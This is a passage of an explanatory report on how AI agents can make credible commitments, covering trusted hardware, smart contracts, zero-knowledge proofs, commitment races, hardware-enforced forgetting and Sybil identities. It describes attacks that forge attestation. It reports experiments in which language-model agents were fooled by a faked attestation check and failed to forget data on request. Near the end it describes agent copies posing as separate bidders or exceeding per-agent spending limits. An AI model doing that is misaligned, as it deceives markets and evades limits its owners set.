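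WireTap was an earlier attack by the same group on machines with an older type of memory. Battering RAM makes two memory addresses point to the same location, which gives the attacker access to protected data. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed it. KU Leuven says the interposer costs less than 50 euros and that the attack works on Intel and AMD servers. Intel acknowledges that both WireTap and Battering RAM can target the attestation keys of SGX, one of its TEE technologies.

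A newer attack is harder to notice. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that discards selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. An attacker can install it in minutes, and it runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier interposers for this type of memory had to slow the memory down. The team used it to forge attestation reports on Intel's newer technology, TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a cost of under $200.

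The manufacturers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. That position makes some sense for a customer who rents a server in a guarded data centre and mainly fears malicious software, but it doesn't help Alice, because the party she wants to bind has physical control of the machine. Researchers often exclude physical attacks too, as *PAL*M* (2026) does in its method for attesting properties of large generative models.

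Bobble could instead run the assistant in somebody else's data centre, but ordinary attestation does not show where a machine is. Sakurai proposes that the data centre's operator sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. Alice then checks that the identifier in the attestation report matches a certificate. A report from a machine under Bobble's desk fails this check even if Bobble has stolen that machine's attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that one processor. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Alice now has to trust the operator and its maintenance staff with the hardware instead of Bobble.

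Some attacks do not need physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. Malicious startup firmware misdirects the security processor's writes, so the table controlling access to protected memory is never set up, although the system reports success. The attack worked every time, and it lets the attacker read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's advisory lists firmware updates, but in September XCA's *Mior* (2026) presented another software-only attack, which redirects both the security processor's reads and its writes to a device the attacker controls.

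A client can also receive a genuine attestation report and still be connected to the wrong server. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server but sends its data to a compromised one.

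### Deposits in smart contracts

A *smart contract* is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. No single participant can change the program or stop it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could pay a deposit into a smart contract that keeps the deposit of anyone who defects. With the usual payoffs, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. A deposit of more than 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

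The players can read the contract and check that the deposits are there. They don't need to know anything about each other's programs, because the deposit changes what each player wants to do. But they have to trust that the contract has no serious bugs and that most of the computers running the blockchain follow its rules. In 2016, an attacker used a bug to take about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Most of Ethereum's users then adopted a version of the ledger that reversed the theft. This let the investors recover their money, but it also showed that enough participants acting together can undo a supposedly irreversible transaction.

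A deposit makes a promise credible only if the expected loss from breaking the promise exceeds the gain. Bobble earns $25,000 by being honest and $150,000 by stealing, so if every theft is detected, the deposit has to exceed $125,000. If only half of thefts are detected, it has to exceed $250,000, which is two and a half times Alice's savings.

The contract must also detect whether Bobble has defected. It can read payments on its own blockchain, but for anything else it relies on an *oracle*, a service that brings in outside data. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle can guarantee that the data came from a particular source, but not that the source is right.

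Commitments on a blockchain can also be exploited because they are public. Suppose an agent places a binding order for 1,000 units of a currency at any price up to $1.10, when the market price is $1.00. Whoever assembles the next block of transactions can buy the units first and resell them to the agent at $1.10, for a profit of up to $100. Profits from choosing, adding or reordering transactions are called *maximal extractable value* (MEV). In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Crapis and colleagues (2023) use examples of MEV to warn that methods for making AI agents cooperate may not withstand opponents with real money at stake. They put the incentives in existing systems at several million to billions of dollars.

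Hiding the order until it is final prevents this kind of manipulation, and one way to hide it is to assemble the block inside a TEE. Allen and colleagues say that nearly half of Ethereum's blocks are now built with trusted computing. But Chuang and colleagues attacked BuilderNet, one such system that processes millions of dollars a month, and showed that a malicious operator could trade ahead of its users undetected.

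### Proving that a model produced an output

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company can use one to prove that an answer came from a particular model while keeping the weights secret. It first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights. After running the model, it proves that the committed weights, applied to the stated input, produce the stated output. The customer can usually check the proof much faster than they could run the model.

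The customer has to trust the mathematics of the proof system and the software that translates the model into equations, but not the company, the owner of the machine or the maker of the processor. The translation usually replaces the model's decimal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so the proof applies to a slightly rounded version of the model.

The main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. In 2024, zkLLM could prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In 2025, zkGPT could do so for GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion parameters) in under 25 seconds, and zkPyTorch needed about 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Much larger models are now common. Kimi K2, which wrote the programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's main experiment, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. If the time grew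 in proportion to the parameters in use, zkPyTorch would take 10 minutes per token, or about a week for an answer of 1,000 tokens. More hardware would shorten this, but for now such proofs are practical only for small models or for rare, important decisions.

The company can still cheat in some ways even with a valid proof. It could run the model with many random seeds, choose the answer it likes best and prove only that one. To prevent this, the two sides can generate the seed together, as in the telephone coin toss. The proof also doesn't show that the input was true, or that the company will act on the output. A smart contract can help with the last problem by releasing a payment only when it receives a valid proof for the decision.

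### Certificates for individual actions

The other side often doesn't care which model made a decision, as long as the action follows an agreed policy. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach a proof of compliance to each important action. The receiving system rejects any action without a valid proof.

Gabbay translates the policy into an expression that equals zero if the action complies and is positive otherwise. The condition "a equals b" becomes (a − b)². To require two conditions at once, the translation adds their expressions, since a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if both are zero. To require at least one of two conditions, it multiplies them. Suppose a payment's total must equal the price plus the fee, and the money must go to account 7 or account 9. The expression is then

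(total − price − fee)² + (account − 7)² × (account − 9)².

Gabbay's certificate names the policy and the action and contains a short cryptographic proof that some data, which may stay private, makes the policy's expression zero. For example, if the price is 40 and the fee is 2, a payment of 42 to account 9 gives zero. The same payment to account 8 gives 1, so the agent cannot produce a valid proof.

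Nobody needs to inspect the agent, so this method avoids the question of whether the inspected code is the code that acts. The agent can be any model, and its owner can change it at any time. But the method still requires trust in the software that translates the policy and in how the system chooses its cryptographic settings, and every route to the action must pass through the check. A certificate shows that an action complies with the policy as written, which may not be what its writers wanted. For example, "invest Alice's savings honestly" is harder to write as an equation than "pay only approved suppliers". Gabbay leaves measurements of the method's overhead to future work.

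### When the mathematics fails

All four methods depend on cryptography, and most cryptography depends on the assumption that certain problems are too hard to solve. Such assumptions can fail suddenly. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys. The American standards agency NIST was still considering SIKE for its quantum-resistant cryptography standards. The attack recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor.

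If the cryptography behind an agent's commitment broke in this way, the damage would depend on what had failed. Someone who could forge a manufacturer's signature could attest to any program on any machine, as in TEE.fail but without stealing a key. Someone who could forge signatures on a blockchain could empty deposits. If a commitment scheme stopped being binding, commitments already opened would be safe, but if it stopped being hiding, anyone who had kept an old unopened commitment could read it. The prime-number envelope of Kalai and colleagues is secure only while nobody can factor large numbers. The same is true of RSA, which is widely used for encryption and signatures, and a large enough quantum computer would break both. NIST published its first standards for methods designed to resist such computers in 2024.

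An agent that makes a long-lasting commitment should have a way to replace its cryptography. But whoever controls the replacement could use it to escape the commitment.

### Races to commit first

Reliable commitments can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose two agents would split $10 equally by default, but each can bind itself in advance to reject anything below $9. If only one commits, the other settles for $1. If both commit, no deal is possible and both get nothing.

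| | Stay flexible | Commit to $9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay flexible** | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| **Commit to $9** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the agents decide at the same time, each commits with probability 80% in the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy. They then fail to reach a deal 64% of the time, and each expects $1.80 instead of $5.

An agent that can see the other has already committed will settle for $1. Each therefore wants to commit first, perhaps before it has learned much about the situation. Daniel Kokotajlo named this the *commitment races* problem in 2019. Software could make it worse, since a program can bind itself within milliseconds. An agent may also gain by refusing to look at the other's commitments, because it then can't be forced to give way.

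Threats create the same incentive. Suppose an agent can cause $10 of damage at a cost of $1 to itself. Without a commitment, the threat isn't believable, because carrying it out would only lose the agent money. If the agent can prove that its program will cause the damage unless it receives $8, the victim is better off paying. If the victim had already committed never to pay, the agent would have no reason to make the threat. But if both commit without knowing about the other's commitment, the program causes the damage and both lose money.

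Conditional commitments don't remove the problem, because there are many equilibria to choose from. In the construction of Kalai and colleagues, the lottery takes place only if both proposals are identical. If one agent proposes an equal lottery and the other proposes a 60% chance of winning for itself, they end up fighting. Kalai and colleagues expect people can usually avoid this by talking first, as they do before signing a contract. Successful cooperation can also harm outsiders. If all the shops in a market promise to match any lower price, none gains by cutting prices, and customers pay the monopoly price.

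### Revealing information on conditions

Agents sometimes make incompatible demands because each knows something the other doesn't. For example, two firms may go to court because each believes it has the stronger case. They could settle if they disclosed their evidence, but a firm that discloses a weak case first invites a harsher demand.

Devices that read each other can solve some problems of this kind. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, someone has buried a treasure in one of three places. Two players live in the first two, and each knows only whether the treasure is in its own. They cannot talk, and both must go to the right place to dig it up. Without devices, they succeed at most two times in three. Suppose a player with the treasure at home chooses a "stubborn" device, which always stays there, and otherwise chooses a "flexible" one. A flexible device goes to the home of a stubborn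 opponent, and to the third place if the opponent is also flexible. The players then always meet at the treasure, because each player's choice of device reveals whether the treasure is at that player's home.

In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study devices that disclose private information only on certain conditions. For example, a firm's device could reveal its evidence only to a device that reveals its own evidence and then accepts a settlement based on both. A rival that planned to exploit the evidence would have to use a different device, and so would learn nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such games, giving conditions under which the agents reach, without a mediator, an outcome that is efficient given everything they know between them. The agents still need attestation, a proof or some other way to show that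 the disclosed information is true.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to reduce the damage when agents still make incompatible commitments. But simply making conflict less harmful can leave both agents worse off. Suppose that in the game above, two agents that both commit to $9 get $1.50 each instead of nothing. Committing is now better whatever the other agent does, so both commit, and each gets $1.50 instead of the $1.80 it expected before.

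A *safe Pareto improvement* changes a game so that every player is better off however they would have played the original. Suppose the two agents settle their dispute at a hearing that costs each of them $1 whatever the outcome. They could agree to skip the hearing, announce the positions they would have taken there, and divide the money as the hearing would have done. Every payoff in the table rises by $1, so neither agent has a new reason to be more or less aggressive. If they play the new game as they would have played the old one, each is certain to be $1 better off. They must also accept the bad outcomes of the original game. If both announce a commitment to $9, for example, neither gets any of the $10.

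Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, call the announcements a *token game*. They also study promises not to use certain actions, and promises that depend on how each player would have acted by default. They consider only commitments that anyone watching the game can verify afterwards. In the example, the other agent only has to compare the announcements with the payments. Nobody needs to read the agents' code or trust their hardware, but breaking a promise must carry a penalty, such as the loss of a deposit or reputation.

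The method also assumes that players treat games with the same strategic structure in the same way. Even when they do, finding an improvement can be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give fast algorithms for some cases and prove that others are NP-hard. In the example, the agents save the cost of the hearing, but if they commit as often as before, they still lose the $10 in 64% of their disputes.

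## Agents that can prove they have forgotten

Remote attestation can show that a piece of information went only to a program that deletes it. An agent can therefore credibly promise to forget what it is about to see, which a person cannot do.

### Arrow's paradox

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described a basic difficulty in selling information. Buyers don't know what the information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

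Buying a secret unseen often fails too. Suppose secrets are worth between 0 and 1 to a buyer, with all values equally likely, and each seller could get 60% of that value elsewhere. At a price of 0.6, every seller accepts, but the average secret is worth only 0.5. At 0.3, only sellers whose secrets are worth less than 0.5 accept, and those secrets average 0.25. The buyer loses money on average at every price and so buys nothing.

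The law only partly protects the seller. A patent makes the invention public, and a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) leaves the seller to detect and prove any misuse. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups looking for funding, which found that many relationships with investors never formed because the founders feared imitation.

### Forgetting as a move in a game

In game theory, what a player knows depends on which situations it can tell apart. *Conditional Recall*, by Christoph Schlegel and Xinyuan Sun, starts from a game with perfect recall and gives one player an extra move, described as swallowing a pill called X. Afterwards, the player can no longer tell apart some situations that it could tell apart before. For example, a player that saw its opponent choose A no longer knows whether the opponent chose A or B.

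The player can take X once, before any of its own moves, and taking it has no effect on the payoffs. Schlegel and Sun require the following:

- A player who doesn't take X knows exactly what it would have known in the original game. A player who takes X remembers having done so.
- X only removes knowledge, and never lets the player distinguish situations that looked alike before.
- The player's decisions keep a consistent order in time, although it may forget whether it has already acted, like the driver at the motorway exits.
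- Forgotten information doesn't come back. If two situations look alike after X, they still look alike when the same moves follow in both.
- The effect is the same whenever the player takes X, so it can forget something it has already seen or commit to forgetting something it is about to see.

The other players see the player take X and can adjust their behaviour in response. For an AI agent, X could be a trusted execution environment (TEE) that runs an instance of a language model and then deletes it.

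### Selling a secret

Schlegel and Sun use X to resolve Arrow's paradox in a game with four equally likely states of the world. Only the seller knows the true state, and the buyer has to choose between actions A and B. The payoffs here are illustrative. In state 1, A earns the buyer 10 and B earns nothing, and in state 2 these payoffs are swapped. In states 3 and 4, the buyer earns 5 from either action, but another customer would pay the seller 2 to learn which of the two is the true state, as long as nobody else knows.

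Without X, a buyer who has seen the state has no reason to pay, so the seller keeps quiet and the buyer guesses. With X, they can use an escrow service, which holds money until certain conditions are met:

1. The buyer pays 4 into escrow before seeing anything.
2. The seller reveals the state.
3. The buyer either keeps the information, in which case the seller gets the money, or takes X and gets a refund.

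In states 1 and 2, keeping the information is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to the buyer, while forgetting it and guessing again is worth 5, so the buyer pays. In states 3 and 4, the buyer has no use for the information, so it takes X, and the seller can still sell to the other customer. On average, the buyer gets 5.5 instead of 5, and the seller gets 3 instead of 1.

After forgetting, the buyer still remembers that it took X, which it would do only in state 3 or 4, so it knows the true state is one of these. The seller's secret keeps its value because the buyer can't tell which one. The buyer must also choose between A and B at random after taking X. If it always chose A, it could refuse to pay in state 1, forget the state, and still earn 10.

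### Bargaining and repeat sales

Forgetting can also strengthen a bargaining position. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a rug is worth $12,000 to a buyer and $2,000 to its vendor. The vendor asks for $10,000, the buyer offers $4,000, and each waits for the other to give in. Some people never give in, and a flexible player can pretend to be one of them. In equilibrium, each flexible player gives in at a random time, so waiting must be worth exactly as much as giving in at once. Each therefore expects to gain only $2,000 from a trade that creates $10,000 of value, and delay destroys most of the rest.

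Suppose the buyer takes X and keeps forgetting how long it has been at the bazaar. Every moment looks the same to it, so the passage of time can't make it change its mind. Schlegel and Sun construct an equilibrium in which the vendor sees this and sells for $4,000. The vendor still gains $2,000, and the buyer's gain rises to $8,000. But only the buyer has X in this example. If the vendor could take it too, each would want to be the first to forget, as in a commitment race.

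Sometimes forgetting protects agents only if the whole group forgets. For example, a gang kills business owners who offer too little protection money, because a violent reputation makes later owners pay more. It would still kill a single owner who had forgotten the gang's past, since the other owners would hear about it. If all the owners forget together and the gang knows this, it gains nothing from a violent reputation.

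Forgetting can also harm the other side. A pharmacy offers a product to the same customers on two days. Each customer's willingness to pay is the same on both days and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the pharmacy remembers the first day, it charges 0.3 and then raises the price to 0.6 for customers who bought. Customers foresee the increase, so only those willing to pay at least 0.6 buy on the first day. These customers, 40% of the total, each pay 0.9 over the two days. Another 30% pay 0.3 on the second day, and the pharmacy earns an average of 0.45 per customer. If it forgets its customers overnight, it charges 0.5 each day, half of them buy on both days, and it earns an average of 0.5.

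So the pharmacy does better by forgetting, but its customers lose more than the pharmacy gains. Their average gain (what the product is worth to them minus what they pay) falls from 0.325 to 0.25.

### A nondisclosure agreement enforced by hardware

Stephenson and colleagues apply the idea to inventions. An invention is worth ω to an investor, but the inventor can earn only αω from it on her own, where α is between 0 and 1. If she explains it before being paid, the investor can use whatever she has explained without paying, a problem economists call *hold-up*. She therefore explains nothing and gets αω, while the investor gets nothing.

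This result assumes that investors never buy an invention unseen. With α = 0.4 and invention values spread evenly between 0 and 1, an investor could offer every inventor 0.4, receive inventions worth 0.5 on average and make a profit. In practice, such an offer would also attract people who had invented nothing.

An *NDAI agreement*, a combination of NDA and AI, replaces the legal promise with a protocol:

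1. Each side places an agent in a TEE. The investor gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives hers the full details of the invention.
2. The inventor's agent shows everything to the investor's agent, and they negotiate a price.
3. Each agent accepts or refuses.
4. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, or time runs out, it deletes the whole session.

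The inventor now loses nothing by disclosing everything to the investor's agent. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from a deal equally. A deal creates ω − αω more than the inventor could earn alone, so she gets

αω + ½(ω − αω) = ω(1 + α)/2.

For an invention worth 0.8 with α = 0.4, the investor pays the inventor 0.56, compared with the 0.32 the inventor would have earned alone. The investor keeps the remaining 0.24 instead of getting nothing.

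A zero-knowledge proof could show that the invention has a certain property, but the investor would have to know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who expects a forklift, receives proof that the product lifts 10,000 pounds and uses little gasoline, pays for it, and finds that it is an elephant. An agent that can see the whole invention is less likely to make this mistake.

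The protocol also removes a safeguard, because a deleted session leaves no transcript. If two competitors' agents used the meeting to fix prices, a regulator would have no record of it.

### How valuable a secret can be

Since a single TEE may fail, Stephenson and colleagues split the secret among TEEs that belong to different providers. Any k of these TEEs can reconstruct the secret together, but any k − 1 have no information about it.

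Suppose k providers collude to steal it. Each breach has an independent probability p of coming to light, so all k go unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^k. In that case, each provider gets ω/k. Otherwise each pays a penalty C, such as the loss of its business. Collusion doesn't pay if

(1 − p)^k × ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)^k) × C.

The most valuable secret that the enclaves can safely hold is therefore worth

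k(1 − (1 − p)^k)C / (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.5 and k = 3, all three breaches go undetected one time in eight, so the limit is 3 × (7/8) ÷ (1/8) = 21 times C. The inequality that Stephenson and colleagues print just before this bound wrongly uses p^k, the probability of detecting all k breaches, as the probability of detecting at least one. That would give a limit of only 0.43C. Their appendix uses the correct form.

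The limit depends heavily on p, the chance that a breach comes to light. Stephenson and colleagues roughly estimate this chance at only 0.5% for a single breach, although larger conspiracies are easier to spot. Three colluding providers face a 4.4% risk, which puts the limit at about 0.14C. The researchers put the penalty, C, at $7.5 billion, based on the future profits of the confidential computing market, so the enclaves could protect a secret worth about $1 billion. That penalty is plausible for a large cloud company, but someone who tampers with a machine on their own premises has much less to lose and may leave no trace that outsiders can see.

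The agents must also study the invention without bringing k shares together in one enclave. Cryptographers have methods for computing on divided data, but running a large language model this way is very slow.

### Agents that make mistakes

An investor's agent might misjudge the price, but two rules limit the damage. The inventor's agent rejects any offer below her share, and the investor's agent can't spend more than its budget. If the investor's agent is as likely to overestimate the price as to underestimate it, half the deals fail, but the investor may still gain on average from the rest.

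The budget makes larger errors tolerable. When the inventor's share is 60%, the investor gains on average as long as errors stay below 0.4 without a budget, or below 0.6 with one, where 1 is the value of the best possible invention. With the 70% share in the example above, the limits are 0.30 and 0.36.

The protocol is robust only for some inventors, although Stephenson and colleagues describe it as surprisingly robust. With the largest errors they consider, up to twice the inventor's share, the investor gains only if that share is below 6/11. The share is (1 + α)/2, so α must be below 1/11, meaning the inventor could earn very little alone. The model also treats errors as random. If the inventor's agent learned to persuade the other agent to overpay, only the budget would limit the loss.

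### Whether language models use the protection

The protocol works only if the inventor's agent discloses the invention. In the ARIA-funded paper *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested ten language models as the inventor's agent. A buyer's agent asked each model for the full technical details of an invention, and the prompt explained the reasoning behind NDAI agreements.

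The researchers tested each model in four versions of the experiment. In one they told the model that it was not in a TEE, and in another that it was. In the other two, they told it that it was in a TEE and had it call a tool to check the attestation, which either passed or failed. They ran each version five times for each of ten inventions and ten models, for 2,000 runs in total. A judge model scored how much confidential detail each reply disclosed, from 0 to 1. The table shows the average over the ten models and the results for six of them.

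| Model | Told "no TEE" | Told "TEE" | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

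A claim of security alone raised average disclosure by almost half. A successful check added little on average, because seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less. After a failed check, every model disclosed less than it did with the claim alone.

Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. However, an agent can't verify its surroundings from text alone, because whoever controls an insecure machine can fake a successful check. The researchers did this themselves, since none of the runs took place in a TEE. The inventor can check the attestation herself before handing over the secret, and then tell her agent to disclose everything. In the experiment, the agent instead had to weigh progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. The judge also scored only the first reply, so some agents may have been holding details back for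 later in the negotiation.

In an earlier trial, Bottazzi and Park gave language models a confidential negotiation zone in the board game Diplomacy. They expected stronger alliances, but the models sent fewer messages and formed fewer, weaker alliances than they did without the zone.

### Forgetting on request

An NDAI agreement deletes an entire session. It is harder to remove one item from the memory of an agent that keeps working. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 long simulated conversations containing 135 requests to forget something, such as a home address or everything about the user's health.

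Each conversation had a second version without the requests to forget, so a system earned credit only for forgetting what it would otherwise have remembered. To pass, it had to stop revealing the information, even when asked trick questions. It also had to keep unrelated memories and remain able to learn similar facts.

The researchers tested six memory systems, and also models that reread the whole conversation. No combination of system and model passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the memory system Mem0 recalled 89.7% of the facts when nobody had asked it to forget them. After a request, it forgot the fact in only 8.5% of the test questions. LangMem forgot the fact in 37.9% with the same model, but correctly answered only 20% of the questions about unrelated facts.

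Several systems cannot delete anything during a conversation, and some store a request to delete something like any other message. Systems may also keep a fact in several forms, such as the original message and a summary, so deleting one leaves the others.

These systems run on ordinary software and take requests in everyday language, so their failure doesn't show that verified deletion is impossible. But it is a good reason to keep secrets away from an agent with a lasting memory. The owner can instead start a separate instance of the model that sees the secret, reports a decision and shuts down.

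### What deletion has to cover

Copying a file leaves no mark on the original, so examining the file can't prove that no copies exist. A convincing proof has to cover everything that happened to the information, showing that it went only to an attested program and that this program had no way of passing it on.

*Intentional Forgetting* (Shands and Talcott, 2021) explains why forgetting takes preparation. Computer systems consist of layers, and information that disappears from one layer often survives in the layer below. For example, a deleted file's contents may remain on the disk. A system therefore has to track sensitive data from the start, or encrypt all of it with one key and later destroy the key. Even after the key is destroyed, anyone who saved the encrypted data and stole a copy of the key can still read the data.

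Sellers have a similar problem. Schlegel and Sun suggest that a buyer could require the seller to take X as well, so that the seller can't sell the information again. But an inventor can't prove that she has no notes at home. An AI agent could prove that it has no other copy only if it had made the discovery inside the TEE and the information had never left.

Even a perfectly isolated session can leak information through its result. If the buyer's agent can choose any of 1,024 seconds in which to walk away, its choice can convey ten bits of the secret. A fixed closing time prevents this, but the parties still have to learn whether there is a deal, and that can also reveal information about the secret.

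An agent's decision can reveal information that the agent has deleted. Schlegel and Sun hope that companies could explore an acquisition without alerting the market, and quote a saying that if an oil company wants to buy your house, there is oil underneath. Once the company has made an offer, deleting its survey doesn't hide the oil. Deletion can also hide how an invention works, but often not that it works. Stephenson and colleagues write that in the Second World War, merely learning that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had succeeded would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends.

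Information a model learned in training is even harder to remove. When a model only reads a secret, its weights stay the same, and the TEE can delete the text along with the model's working memory. Training on the secret changes many weights slightly, and no single weight contains it. Researchers have developed *machine unlearning* methods to remove the influence of particular training data, but a model that no longer mentions a fact may still have traces of it. The owner can be sure the secret is gone only by restoring the weights from before that training, which also discards everything the model has learned since. An attested program can avoid this problem by keeping the weights fixed.

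### Programs that run only once

Sometimes the owner of a secret wants to answer just one question about it. A borrower might let a lender ask whether she can afford a particular loan. If the lender could ask about many different amounts, it would soon find out the largest loan she could afford.

*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) proposed a primitive for this purpose. A *one-time program* runs on a single input of the user's choice and then becomes useless. Like the comparison with an ideal trusted party, the definition uses a simulator. An efficient simulator must be able to learn from a single answer whatever an efficient attacker can learn from the program. In the example, the borrower would give the lender a one-time program containing her finances, and the lender would enter one amount.

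Software alone can't provide this, because the lender can copy all the files first and then run each copy with a different amount. *Quantum one-time programs* (2012) points out that assuming certain mathematical problems are hard to solve doesn't help either, because the lender can copy a program without understanding it.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore add a very simple device, the *one-time memory*. It stores two keys, gives the user whichever one the user asks for, and never releases the other. The construction works as follows:

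1. The borrower turns her program into a network of simple logical operations and encrypts it. Each bit of the input now has two keys, one for 0 and one for 1.
2. She puts each pair of keys into its own device, and gives the lender the devices and the encrypted program.
3. To enter 101, the lender takes the key for 1 from the first device, the key for 0 from the second and the key for 1 from the third. These keys let it compute the answer for 101.

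To try 100 as well, the lender would need the other key from the third device, which it can no longer get. The device needs only one tamper-proof bit that records whether it has been used, and memory that doesn't leak a key it has never read.

Such devices never became a standard part of computers. *One-Time Programs from Commodity Hardware* (Eldridge, Goel and colleagues, 2022) replaces them with the lockboxes found in many phones and cloud services, which store a key under a password and delete it after too many wrong guesses. In the simplest version, each input bit has two lockboxes, one with the password 0 and the other with the password 1, in random order. Each allows one guess. An honest user tries the same bit on both, which opens one and deletes the key in the other. A cheat who wants both keys has to guess which box has which password, and succeeds half the time. If each key depends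 on ten boxes, the chance falls to 1 in 184,756.

A TEE can enforce the rule more directly by refusing to run a program twice, provided the machine's owner can't return it to an earlier state. But no method makes the user forget the output. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019) gives the example of a program that outputs a film, which the user can record and watch again.

Quantum physics offers another approach, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. This isn't enough for a program that always gives the same answer to the same input, because the user can run the program, read the answer, reverse the computation to recover the original state, and start again with a different input.

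*Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (Gunn and Movassagh, 2024) avoids the problem for programs with sufficiently unpredictable outputs, which can include generative AI models. The user receives a quantum token that can sign one input. The program runs only on a signed input, and derives its random choices from the input and the signature. Reading the output uses up the token. The program must also be obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that it still runs but reveals nothing about how it works. The proof assumes perfect obfuscation, and Stephenson and colleagues describe the leading approach to obfuscation as still largely theoretical.

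*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to programs that remember earlier inputs, again using an idealised form of obfuscation. The owner of an AI model could issue a token that lets a user have a conversation of, say, 100 questions without contacting the owner again. The user couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation or continue it in two different directions.

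## Many copies of one agent

Anyone who has an agent's files can *fork* it, which means starting two or more agents from its state. Forking raises three questions that seldom come up with people: how many agents there are, which of them may act for the owner, and whether they decide independently.

### One party with many names

A marketplace that gives each account one vote, or trusts a seller because it has fifty good reviews, relies on different accounts belonging to different parties. In a *Sybil attack*, one party opens many accounts and passes them off as separate participants.

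*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. Suppose a network admits any account that solves a puzzle, and the puzzle takes an ordinary computer an hour. Someone with ten times the computing power can open ten accounts in that hour, so the puzzle works only if all participants have similar resources. They must also solve their puzzles at the same time, because otherwise one computer can solve several in turn. *Identity Amortization* (2026) studies how much an additional identity really takes when a system demands resources for each one.

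Douceur's paper opens with Judith Donath's remark that people can supposedly have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy used to limit this, because someone posing as fifty customers had to write each customer's messages and remember who had written what. Fifty copies of an agent can do this without supervision. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or almost 90 agents per person, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

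*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation system can withstand Sybil attacks. A system is symmetric if an account's score depends only on the pattern of ratings between accounts. An attacker can build a fake copy of the whole network, in which one of the attacker's accounts has the same position as the most trusted real account and so gets the same score. Some systems that measure trust from particular starting accounts resist such attacks, but somebody has to choose those accounts.

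### False names in auctions

In an auction, a bidder can gain by posing as several bidders. Suppose two adjacent parking spaces are sold under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, which gives the spaces to whoever values them most in total and charges each winner the loss its presence causes the other bidders. Carol has a lorry, so she needs both spaces and values the pair at $80. Dan values each space at $25. If both bid honestly, Carol wins and pays $50, because without her Dan would have won both spaces, which are worth $50 to him. Under this rule, no bidder using a single name can gain by lying.

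Now Dan enters under two names, and each name bids $80 for one space. Together they outbid Carol. Without the first name, the other bidders could get a total value of at most $80, and they still get $80 with it, from the second name's bid. The first name appears to cause no loss, so it pays nothing. The same is true of the second name, so Dan gets both spaces free, although Carol values them more.

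Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004), in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*, showed that the VCG rule has this weakness and proved that no rule for auctions of this kind can both resist false names and always produce an efficient result. *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (2010) gives a condition on bidders' values, called concavity, under which the VCG rule is safe. Concavity roughly means that a bidder adds less value when more others are present. Carol's need for both spaces violates it, because neither of Dan's names can displace her without the other.

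Dan could also have asked a friend to bid, but the friend might want a share or tell somebody, whereas copies of his own agent need no share. If a spending limit applies to each agent separately, the copies can together spend several times that limit.

### Counting owners

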